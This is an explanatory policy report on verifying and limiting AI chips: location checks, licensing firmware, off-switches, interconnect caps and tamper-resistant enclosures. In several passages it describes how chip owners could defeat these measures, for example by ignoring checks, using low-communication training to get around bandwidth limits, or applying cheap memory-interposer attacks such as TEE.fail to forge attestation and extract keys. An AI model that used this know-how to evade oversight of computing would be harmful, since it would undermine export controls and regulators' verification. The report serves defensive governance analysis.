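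Companies with data that must stay in one country also want location checks, to confirm where their cloud provider processes it. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Smith, Lopez et al., 2026), a draft internet standard whose contributors include engineers from Intel, Telefónica and Oracle, defines a hardware-backed proof of location for this purpose. Brass and Aarne caution that most existing methods are designed to catch a cloud provider that moves data abroad to save money. A chip smuggler has a much stronger incentive to cheat than such a provider does.

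### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, is mainly a monitoring service for data centers. The operator installs a small open-source program, or agent, on each server. According to Converge Digest, the agent collects data on the GPUs, CPUs, network links, power and temperature. It sends this data to Nvidia's cloud service, which Nvidia says checks the GPUs' integrity with the same Remote Attestation Service that supports confidential computing.

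In December 2025, before the tool's release, TRT World quoted an Nvidia official as saying that it would locate a chip by using the GPU's confidential-computing functions and measuring communication delays with servers run by Nvidia. This is the landmark method, with the manufacturer as the verifier. Nvidia later confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae.

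The reports go first to the operator, who sees them on a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. TechSpot says the dashboard shows the physical location of GPUs, along with their health and energy use. Because Nvidia hosts the dashboard, it also holds the data, and a regulator sees the data only if the operator or Nvidia passes it on. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia now requires some overseas AI cloud companies to use the tool, which verifies their chips and locations for audits by the US Commerce Department.

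Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. For comparison, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites a think-tank estimate that about 100,000 controlled GPUs were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. The GPUs covered are unlikely to be the ones that worry regulators, because Nvidia launched the tool as an optional service and a company planning to divert its chips had no reason to sign up.

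Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but according to Converge Digest it can attest only Blackwell and Rubin models. Without attestation, a report about a Hopper GPU is unsigned and comes from software on the owner's own server, so the owner can alter it.

### A chip that does not answer

The simplest way to defeat a location check is to ignore it. The Fleet Intelligence agent is read-only, so it cannot slow or stop a GPU. If the owner deletes the agent or blocks its connection, the chip disappears from the dashboard and keeps working normally.

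To make such silences informative, Brass and Aarne recommend a registry of each chip's owner and expected location, as does the implementation plan. The plan would also require owners to report when they resell or retire a chip, and would flag a chip only after suspicious readings had continued for hours or days.

A few chips will always disappear for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, an honest owner of 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to faults. A dishonest owner could pass off a similar number of diverted chips as broken, but couldn't explain the loss of 2,000 in a month that way. A regulator could reduce even small-scale diversion by asking to see the broken chips.

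The more serious gap comes before installation, because a chip in a crate can't respond to a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method would therefore not detect diversion in transit or from a warehouse. Smugglers commonly use this route. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor often imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China, after which the shell company disappears.

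If every chip had to check in with a landmark for the first time within, say, 30 days of delivery, a missing shipment would come to light after a month instead of after a long investigation. The chips might already be running in China by then. The exporter could refuse to sell to the same buyer again, which would deter a distributor that wants regular supplies but not a company created for a single purchase. Exporters could limit how many chips go missing by sending new customers small batches and releasing each batch only after the previous one had checked in.

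### What dedicated hardware would add

Timing can verify a chip's location only if the signing key exists nowhere but in that chip. An owner who copied the key could install it in a small computer near the approved site and send the chip anywhere. That computer would answer every challenge correctly and on time. James Petrie, a compute-security specialist, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and is very small and difficult to remove, though it might be possible with specialised tools.

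A hardened location module would keep the key inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. With its own network connection, the module could also respond faster than a GPU that has to communicate through a CPU, which would tighten the distance limit. But the module must be impossible to separate from the accelerator. Otherwise the owner could leave the module plugged in at the approved address and move the accelerator elsewhere.

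The flexHEG design addresses separation by putting its guarantee processor on the accelerator's data path. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding location checks to an existing flexHEG would probably be easy and take less than a year. It also argues that a strong flexHEG would make location checks unnecessary. A government has much less reason to care which country a device is in if the device reliably enforces the agreed rules anywhere, so location checks alone are a poor reason to build a flexHEG.

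Dedicated hardware could also act on the result of a location check. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that works out its own location and restricts its operation in a forbidden area. Brass and Aarne point out that such a chip might need a reliable internal clock to measure the time since it last proved its location. A module that only reports location has the same weakness as Nvidia's agent, since the owner can unplug the module and keep using the accelerator.

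Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences between chips instead of by a stored key. Their proof of concept recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. The V100 and B200 measurements also used a hardware fingerprint to link the timing to a particular chip. If fingerprinting proves reliable across many thousands of GPUs, it could protect existing chips against key theft without new hardware. But an attacker might learn to imitate a fingerprint, so the method needs adversarial testing before a regulator relies on it.

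### Inspections and declarations

A government can also check locations without using the chips at all. Avellar and Grunewald rate several methods that a regulator could introduce within about a year:

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Forged papers and resale through intermediaries |
| Video inspection | Medium | Staged or AI-generated footage |
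| On-site inspection | High | High labour costs and dummy equipment |
| Recall of randomly chosen chips | High | Swapped serial numbers and replicas |
| Delay-based check | High | No information before installation |

An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If 1,000 of a company's 10,000 chips are missing and the inspector asks to see 30 chosen at random from the sales records, the chance of finding all 30 present is about 4%. Random sampling can also work without a visit, by recalling chips. The owner gets 24–48 hours to send the selected chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office, which is probably too little time to bring them back from another country.

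Inspectors can be fooled, though. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for servers already shipped to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming serial numbers with an attestation from a powered-on chip, because a non-working replica cannot sign a challenge. The inspector's laptop would then serve as a landmark a few metres from the chip.

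The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would accept inspections, sworn company declarations or ping-based checks, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review. A declaration costs almost nothing and gives prosecutors something to use against a company that lied. But it contains no independent evidence, and a shell company that expects to vanish will sign a false one.

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded that ping-based checks and physical inspections were the two best methods. Its accompanying cost-benefit analysis found ping-based checks more cost-effective, and Infobae reports that CSET also found them the cheapest of the bill's three options. It is surprising that declarations were not the cheapest, unless the ranking includes the cost of verifying them. CSET recommends a ping-based system backed by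 a small number of inspections.

A landmark can ping thousands of chips every day at little extra cost, whereas every inspection takes staff time and travel. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, is short of staff and money. Its requested budget for 2027 is $450 million, and the landmark network would cost between 0.6% and 2.8% of that. The agency could then send its inspectors to sites where chips had not responded or had responded too slowly.

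### Which owners existing features can check

Existing hardware comes closer to being enough for verifying location than for any other function. The chip has to sign a random number, which it can already do, and the verifier needs no information about the owner's code or data. Most of the missing parts are outside the chip: a registry, a landmark network and a duty to respond.

These features should be sufficient for domestic companies and large foreign cloud providers, which have contracts and reputations to protect and expect to buy more chips. Brass and Aarne think that even imperfect checks would probably deter covert adversaries, who would have to keep their false locations believable all the time. The features are weakest against disposable shell companies, which don't need to attack the protocol. A hardened module would therefore do no more to stop them than ordinary firmware, unless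 the chip also refused to work without a successful check.

A location check cannot stop a restricted company from renting chips in a permitted country, because the chips stay there and pass every test while the company uses them over the internet. Catching this requires cloud providers to check who their customers are.

States are harder to check. A government could pay specialists to extract keys, lay private cables or take over landmarks on its own territory. If it openly holds smuggled chips, it can keep them offline. Under a treaty, the verifier would want to know that declared chips were still in declared data centers, some of them inside the rival's borders. According to the implementation plan, China's filtered and centralised internet would cause long and irregular network delays. A sealed landmark inside each data center would avoid the long network route, but the parties would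 have to agree to its installation, inspect it and trust that no state had copied the keys.

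## Limiting what a chip can do

A limit makes the chip, or the job it is running, depend on something the owner cannot supply alone, whereas a meter or a location check leaves the owner free to carry on and accept the consequences. In most proposals, the owner needs a signed license. Others restrict which chips can exchange data at full speed, or withhold the key to a model.

### Offline licensing

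The 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues describes the basic scheme. A signed license gives a chip an allowance, use depletes it, and a chip with nothing left falls to 1% of its normal performance, in Ansari's summary. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update:

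1. The owner sends the regulator the ID numbers of its chips, by email if necessary, and the regulator decides whether the owner may use them.
2. For each chip, the regulator signs a small file containing the chip's ID, a license number and an allowance.
3. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a license in the chip's memory. It checks the signature, the chip ID, and whether the license number is higher than any already used.
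4. The firmware records the license number, so that the owner cannot use the license again, and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero the chip stops, and the firmware looks for another license.

Petrie counts the allowance in clock cycles because the aim is to switch chips on or off, not to judge what they are doing. The example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The owner can carry the license file to the chip, so the chip needs no network connection.

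RAND's fallback to 1% speed is less severe than Petrie's full stop, but it would still rule out large training runs. The 10,000-chip cluster that reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days would need about eight years at that speed. An owner whose license had lapsed by mistake could still run diagnostics. But chips in a large job wait for one another, so a single lapsed license could slow the whole job.

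Existing chips may already have the necessary parts. Besides signed firmware, the scheme needs *rollback protection*, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older version without the restriction. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists both. Rollback protection requires some memory that the owner cannot rewrite, so Petrie infers that the H100 has all the necessary parts, but notes that it is unclear how much of this memory is free. The memory may consist of fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, with perhaps tens or hundreds unused. If each license used one of 100 spare fuses, licenses would have to last an average of 18 days to cover five years. Alternatively, the chip could issue a random number at every start-up and accept only a license made for that number. This saves memory, but every restart requires a reply from the regulator.

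Chips already in use are harder to cover, because their owners have to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install it, or make installation a condition of easier approval for future purchases. An attestation report could then confirm that a chip has the new firmware and can't return to an older version. These measures wouldn't persuade a smuggler who already has the chips to install the update, so it would mainly protect against later theft or diversion from owners who had installed it.

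New chips could have a stronger version of the firmware scheme. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a US think tank, sketched a hardened security module that would keep a chip from running unless it had valid, current firmware and, where the rules required one, an up-to-date license. The regulator could issue the same kind of license for both versions, so Petrie sees the firmware scheme as a way to start the licensing system before the better hardware is available.

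### Intel's licensed features

The RAND report compares offline licensing to Intel On Demand, under which Intel sold server processors with some features locked and charged customers to unlock them. The procedure in Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* resembles Petrie's. The customer orders a feature, receives a code by email, and enters it with the processor's ID number on a website, which generates an activation key. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* explains that customers could pay once or according to use. The locked features were mostly accelerators for particular jobs, though one was Software Guard Extensions, an Intel TEE.

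Intel appears to have dropped the scheme. Tom's Hardware, citing the news site Phoronix, reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documentation from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature. Neither outlet cites an announcement from Intel. Ansari's April 2026 paper, following RAND, still describes the product as commercially viable, which now looks out of date.

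On Demand is good evidence that a manufacturer can tie signed permissions to individual processors and sell them through ordinary channels. It is much weaker evidence that customers will accept such permissions. Buyers objected to paying again for circuits they already owned, even though the processors worked normally without the extras. Offline licensing would instead lock the whole chip and require repeated renewals.

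### Off-switches throughout the chip

Firmware licensing relies on one check, and an owner who found a flaw in it could perhaps exploit the same flaw on thousands of chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would repeat the check thousands of times across each chip, using the small security blocks that could also serve as meters. Each block works independently:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number.
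2. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a license for each number and sends the licenses back.
4. Each block checks its own license and, if it is valid, does its part of the chip's work until the new allowance runs out.

Each block's function can be very simple. In Petrie's smallest example, the block directs packets of data inside the chip, left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. If even a few blocks stop, the chip's results are wrong. An owner would therefore have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas an attack on firmware might need to exploit only one flaw. The blocks are off by default because nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown place.

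Firmware cannot add circuits to a finished chip, so this design needs new chips and the cooperation of their designer. Small processors like those already on Nvidia's GPUs could collect the numbers and distribute the licenses, since the blocks' security does not depend on anything outside them.

The random numbers also have to leave the data center, which is awkward for operators who keep their machines offline. Petrie estimates the output at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that it could raise concerns about data leaks. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would be about 160 kilobytes. If a million such chips needed two licenses per block per day, the authoriser would have to sign 20 billion licenses a day, or about 230,000 per second.

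Petrie suggests mixing several types of block on one chip to avoid depending on a single method. Some could use secret keys instead of public-key signatures, which a future quantum computer might break. Others could use no cryptography. Such a block would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each license would consist of 50 of them, chosen at random. About 100 licenses over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded every license would then know about half of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25. Trying all 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) combinations would take about a year if the block allowed one attempt per second.

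### Limiting the links between chips

Frontier training needs thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, so a government could restrict the connections between chips without slowing the chips themselves. In RAND's *fixed-set* proposal, the supplier assembles a group of chips, called a pod, and authorises each one to connect at full speed only to the others. Links to the outside are slow. The chips use their roots of trust to check these connections, and a chip shuts down if it detects an unapproved neighbour or altered firmware.

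One proposed limit would keep bandwidth outside the pod under 1 GB/s, about a hundredth of what a current Nvidia network card can carry. Ansari traces the proposal to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

GPUs in large clusters fail often, and a fixed list of approved chips makes them difficult to replace. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative called an *adjustable cap*, which gives each chip a cryptographic identity and a maximum number of partners. Only a regulator or other trusted party can change that maximum.

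Cluster-management software shows an operator how the chips are connected, but the owner controls that software. Network cards and switches are harder to alter, but they detect only the devices directly attached to them, so they can't measure the size of the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and limiting who receives the keys. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt their NVLink traffic, so if Nvidia wrote the signed firmware, it could perhaps confine these and later chips to a pod. Ansari considers limits built into the chip speculative but thinks outside infrastructure could impose limits in the near term.

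Even if pods are well built, an owner may be able to join several of them by compromising only a few chips and using them as a bridge. Licensing doesn't have this weakness, because an owner who wants to use 10,000 unlicensed chips has to defeat the lock on all 10,000. Data could also travel between pods through the CPUs in each server, though more slowly.

### Training over slow links

New training methods can get around a bandwidth cap without tampering. In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and works on different data, and the groups combine their results after every step. In low-communication training, the groups combine their results only after many steps.

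Consider pods that each train a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange involves about 140 GB. Suppose that one training step takes 10 seconds, that a pod has a single link to the outside, and that it does no other work during an exchange. The share of time it spends waiting would be:

| Speed of the outside link | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 500 steps |
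|---|---|---|
| 100 GB/s | 12% | 0.03% |
| 1 GB/s | 93% | 3% |
| 0.1 GB/s | 99% | 22% |

The 1 GB/s cap would severely slow the first method but barely affect the second. For the second method to spend half its time waiting, the cap would have to be about 28 megabytes per second. That is slower than some home internet connections and would hamper legitimate work such as loading data. The calculation leaves out any loss in training quality from combining results less often and any gain from compressing the data. Ansari found no published analysis of what cap would stop frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing.

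Ansari reports that startups have already used such methods to pre-train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are far smaller than frontier models, but nothing in the calculation above rules out larger runs, so 10 billion parameters should be read as a minimum for what the methods can do.

Pod size is a separate constraint, because each pod normally has to hold a full copy of the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for this model. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, so a limit of eight chips per pod would force the developer to use slower workarounds. A 72-GPU rack would have ample room. Small pods would also inconvenience many users who have no interest in frontier training.

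O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to affect licensing much less, because every chip needs its own license wherever it is. Licensing also works against some other ways of avoiding compute thresholds. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on developers who copy a larger model's abilities into a smaller one, or who use more computation to run a model instead of to train it. A rule based on the size of a training run misses both methods, but a license that counts clock cycles covers any use of the chip. Better algorithms would still let the owner do more with the same number of cycles.

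### Releasing keys only to approved chips

Attestation can restrain a chip's owner who needs something from someone else, though it cannot stop the chip from working. For example, a model's owner can release the model's decryption key only to approved software. The key disappears when the machine shuts down, so the model's owner can decide at every restart whether to release it again.

Before renewing a chip's license, a regulator could ask for an attestation report confirming that the chip has current firmware and has used up its earlier licenses, which Petrie recommends to prevent stockpiling. The regulator could also require a fast reply to a landmark server or a complete log of recent work. A chip that stopped reporting would then run out of allowance, so the regulator would not have to find out why it had stopped.

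Licenses and decryption keys restrain only the chip owners who need them. A company whose chips require licenses has to keep renewing them, whatever model it runs. Withholding a decryption key controls who can use an existing closed model, but it does not affect a developer that trains its own model on chips without a licensing lock, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Controlling new training as well requires chips that cannot work without a license.

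Petrie's 2025 paper proposes combining the two approaches in future, with licenses that permit only approved workloads or particular model weights. The chip would then have to recognise the workload, which is much harder than counting cycles.

### When the license system fails

If chips turn off by default, honest owners will lose the use of them when the connection to the authoriser fails and their allowance runs out. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backup. NVIDIA already offers a license server that customers can run in their own data centers. It works without a connection to NVIDIA and can have a backup. A similar server could store governance licenses, but the embedded blocks would gain little from it, because they lose their allowance whenever the power goes off and then need licenses for new random numbers.

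Longer licenses make outages less harmful but give thieves more time. If somebody stole the 10,000-chip cluster with 90 days of allowance left, they could complete a run of 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP before the chips stopped. With seven days left, they could complete 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Longer licenses also delay a regulator who wants to halt training in an emergency, since every chip can continue until its allowance runs out.

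Faults in the security blocks could also disable legitimate chips. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, and each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 1% of chips would have at least one faulty block. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this risk with the methods they use for the many other components on a chip.

Theft of the authoriser's private key would be worse, because the thief could issue unlimited licenses. A regulator could replace the public key in the firmware version through an update, but an owner using forged licenses would have no reason to install it. The public key in the embedded blocks is built into the circuit and cannot be changed. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips, keeping them in dedicated security hardware, and requiring several parties to sign each license. An attacker or an accident could also destroy every copy of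 the key, which would permanently disable the chips. Backups in several places reduce this risk, but each copy has to be protected from theft.

A regulator might also refuse a license by mistake or for political reasons, which is a particular worry for foreign buyers. Petrie would keep the decision away from chip makers because of their commercial interests. The draft US Chip Security Act described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* would protect owners by prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. It would also postpone measures such as performance throttling until after a feasibility study.

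Requiring several signatures on each license does not protect owners from regulators who refuse to sign, and may make refusal more likely. If six of nine regulators have to sign, any four can stop every chip by withholding their signatures. Letting any one of the nine sign alone would mean that all of them had to refuse before an owner was shut out, but a thief would need only one key. Ansari notes that proposals to require agreement among several countries before disabling chips are still only concepts. If licenses expire by default, such a requirement would mean letting a small number of countries renew them, which increases the risk from key theft.

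## Security against an owner who can open the machine

Metering, location checks and licensing all rely on a key or code inside a machine that someone else owns and can work on unsupervised for years. A mechanism that resists attacks over the internet may still fail when the owner opens the machine, and chip makers are often vague about which kind of attack they mean.

### What the vendors promise

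Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's confidential computing covers, and "sophisticated physical attacks" among those it does not. Their example of a basic attack uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board that an attacker inserts into a connection to record or alter the signals. One of Nvidia's stated goals is to stop interposers on the PCIe link or the server's DDR memory from leaking data or code.

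Nvidia controls only part of this security. The GPU encrypts its own traffic over PCIe, but data in the server's main memory depends on the CPU's encryption, which comes from Intel or AMD on most servers. Neither company promises the protection that Nvidia's goal requires. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. AMD told Goodin (2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*) that SEV-SNP can help against someone who removes memory modules and reads them elsewhere. SEV-SNP's *threat model*, the list of attacks a product claims to withstand, excludes tampering with memory traffic on a running machine.

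Customers could easily miss these exclusions. Goodin found confusing or false claims about physical protection from more than a dozen organisations, besides well-known ones such as Microsoft, Meta and Signal. HD Moore, a security researcher he interviewed, was surprised that Intel and AMD exclude physical access when "it's the entire point".

### Three cheap attacks

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 showed how much the exclusions matter. All three exploit *deterministic* encryption, which always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext. An attacker who records enough ciphertext can start to recognise the data it represents. Nvidia avoids this on the PCIe link by changing an input to the encryption with every message. Intel's early TEEs, on personal computers, also had stronger memory encryption, but they protected at most 512 megabytes. The stronger method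 would badly slow down server TEEs, which protect up to a terabyte.

| Attack | Reported equipment cost | Memory type | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | DDR4 | Read and write access to memory protected by Intel's SGX |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

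Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap and TEE.fail. The cost figures for Battering RAM and WireTap come from eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on DDR5 memory, which servers with recent GPUs use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but they built theirs from secondhand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

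TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. A burglar would find that control very hard to get, but the server's owner already has it.

The team forged the CPU's half of the attestation and took the GPU's half from a different computer, without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. This worked because Nvidia's reports did not tie a GPU to a particular virtual machine. The team then ran a chatbot interface and a programming notebook with no TEE protection while passing Nvidia's attestation.

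TEE.fail therefore affects some governance mechanisms more than others. It defeats an attested training log, which depends on the CPU's TEE to run the logging program and protect its session key. A timing-based location check depends on the GPU's key, which TEE.fail did not extract, and if the owner used a borrowed GPU to answer the check, the check would still measure that GPU's position. Licensing firmware also runs on the GPU. A GPU's main memory is in the same package as its processor, so there is no socket where an attacker could insert a board, though that doesn't rule out more expensive attacks.

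The vendors mostly declined to treat the attacks as flaws in their products. Intel did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public vulnerability catalogue, and it says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the newer attack does not change its position. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. It gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which responds to a report from a group that included several of the Battering RAM researchers. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. This gives a verifier little assurance, because the TEE.fail attack breaks TDX and the owner runs the physical controls.

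### Attacks that need no screwdriver

An owner may not have to open the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack from a 2026 USENIX Security paper. It lets whoever runs an AMD server read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. The researchers reported a 100% success rate without physical access or code running inside the virtual machine.

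Fabricked is one of a series of attacks on confidential computing. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a software attack on SEV-SNP in 2023 and two attacks on TDX in 2024. In February 2025, Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check the signature on microcode, the lowest-level code in a CPU. The weakness allowed malicious microcode to load under SEV-SNP.

Flaws like these are often easier to fix than deterministic encryption, because the manufacturer can change the faulty code. Vendors sometimes do this even for attacks outside their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* reports that researchers with physical access found a possible way to run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD considered this attack out of scope but began releasing mitigations in December 2025. A verifier can then require the corrected firmware, but it cannot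 know about flaws that the owner has found and kept secret.

### What a stolen attestation key is worth

If a hospital processes patient records in a cloud TEE and somebody steals the server's attestation key, an impostor could collect the hospital's data. The breach is serious, but it exposes only what the hospital sends, and the hospital can move to a provider it trusts more. The company that runs the server will normally want to prevent the theft.

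In governance, the server's owner has the strongest reason to steal the key. With it, the owner can sign a log of a permitted job that never ran, while the real hardware does something else. The owner can do this repeatedly and from any computer. Goodin points out that with a stolen Intel key, even another company's CPU can pass as Intel-protected. The verifier would not know when the theft happened, so every earlier report from that server would also become doubtful.

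If the verifier keeps a register of machines, an owner cannot use a single extracted key to fake a whole data center. The verifier would notice 2,000 servers reporting under one identity, so the owner would have to extract a key from each server to falsify all their logs. Ansari's argument that chip-by-chip attacks do not scale concerns specialised laboratory work, such as editing a chip's circuits. Goodin, by contrast, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. At that rate, 2,000 servers would take about 100 hours. Even if each server took 30 minutes, five people working 40-hour weeks could finish in about five weeks.

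In some designs, stealing one key can compromise the whole system. Secret Network, a blockchain service, kept the same master key in the TEEs of all its validators, the machines that run the network. Chuang and colleagues showed, on their own equipment, that an attacker could extract a private key from one machine and use it to obtain the master key, which gave access to all the network's confidential data. A governance scheme that stored the same secret in every chip would have the same weakness, so each chip needs its own secret.

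### Revocation and other remedies

The usual response to a stolen key is *revocation*, in which the manufacturer tells verifiers to stop accepting the key's certificate. But someone has to discover the theft first, and an owner who has extracted a key from its own server will not report it. The Intel machines that Chuang and colleagues broke had a fully up-to-date security status, so their attestation reports showed no sign of a problem.

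Intel could instead revoke every vulnerable model, but that would take attestation away from a huge number of honest owners. Intel says TEE.fail applies to the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and to Xeon 6.

Better memory encryption would solve more of the problem, but only in future processors. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update could change the encryption in existing ones, and it says fuller protection would add significantly to the cost of running a server. Its newer processors have an integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses, but Intel does not claim that this mode stops the passive recording used in WireTap and TEE.fail. In the meantime, programmers can mix a changing counter into sensitive data so that the ciphertext never repeats, but they have to redesign the memory layout of each program.

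Nvidia could close another gap by tying each GPU's report to the virtual machine that uses that GPU. An owner would then need a genuine GPU in the server, but could still forge a CPU report to hide what software was sending work to that GPU.

The remedies users have adopted fastest rely on knowing who has the hardware. Secret Network stopped accepting new machines and kept a list of trusted ones. Other services now check that a server is in a reputable cloud data center. Intel recommends a similar approach, since a company can use the platform certificates it holds to show which machines it controls.

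These measures work for a customer who trusts Amazon or Google to guard the building. They could also help a domestic regulator that trusts the cloud provider, although Goodin notes that a government might be able to order a provider to attack its own servers. They do not help when the verifier suspects the data center's operator. A timing check on the CPU does not solve this problem either, because it assumes that nobody has copied the key.

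### Seals, sensors and self-destruction

After a successful TEE.fail attack, the attacker can remove the equipment and does not need it again. An inspector who opens the server a month later may find nothing wrong. An enclosure around the server would at least leave evidence of the intrusion, and a more elaborate one could prevent the attacker from obtaining anything useful.

Tamper-evident enclosures are the simpler kind. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, and note that data centers usually have cameras already. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doing so undetected on a large share of the machines in a data center would be much harder.

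A tamper-responsive enclosure has to detect an intrusion and act on it, even when the machine is unplugged. One design embeds a fine conducting mesh in the walls and constantly measures its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, sudden temperature changes and disturbances in the power supply. A battery keeps the sensors running. Petrie and Aarne propose spreading independent sensors around the enclosure so that an attacker could not disable them all by attacking a single spot.

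The response depends on what the enclosure protects. To keep secrets, it can erase the keys and stop sending a regular "all OK" signal, which tells the verifier to investigate. To enforce a limit on future use, it has to destroy the accelerator, because a chip without its keys might still be able to train a model. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- A charged capacitor sends a damaging voltage through critical parts of the chip. Manufacturers could add this to existing designs fairly easily.
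- Thousands or millions of tiny *antifuses*, which a high voltage permanently connects, scramble the chip's internal settings. This is very effective but has to be part of the chip from the start.
- A small charge of nanothermite burns through the chip. This is the most experimental option.

A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) can protect keys without a battery. It derives a secret key from tiny physical variations that nobody can reproduce exactly, such as the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. The device never stores the key while powered off. Damaging the wall changes these properties, so the device can no longer derive the key it needs to sign reports or decrypt its data.

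A PUF can take seconds to produce its key, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond, so a fast attack may succeed before damage to the PUF has any effect. The key then has to travel through ordinary wires and registers, where a well-equipped attacker might read it. For enforcement, the chip would need to depend on something that only the PUF key can decrypt, such as its firmware. But one decrypted copy of the firmware would let an attacker revive every chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

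### The record so far

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for security devices that store and use cryptographic keys, and level 4 is its highest rating. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with that rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. The makers disclose little about how the protection works. This secrecy may help keep attackers out, but it would be awkward for flexHEG, whose design outsiders are supposed to be able to inspect.

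An intelligence agency that broke one of the devices would not publish its results, so the absence of a published break is weak evidence that they would withstand such an agency. Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. No enclosure for a frontier accelerator has a public record of surviving a state-level attack, and the certified devices do a very different job from a GPU that trains models around the clock.

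Petrie's embedded off-switches would not need an enclosure, but Ansari doubts that about 40,000 transistors per security block is enough. Smartcard and payment terminal manufacturers have learned that resisting voltage glitches and power measurements takes extra circuitry, which the proposal does not fully account for.

### Heat and repair

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the wall goes around the cooling plate too, air or liquid has to pass through it, and every opening could admit a probe.

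Petrie and Aarne propose forcing cooling air through metal-coated foam, which leaves no straight path into the enclosure. Radio sensors could detect any change in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. These designs are plausible but still need testing at the temperatures and power levels of a working AI server.

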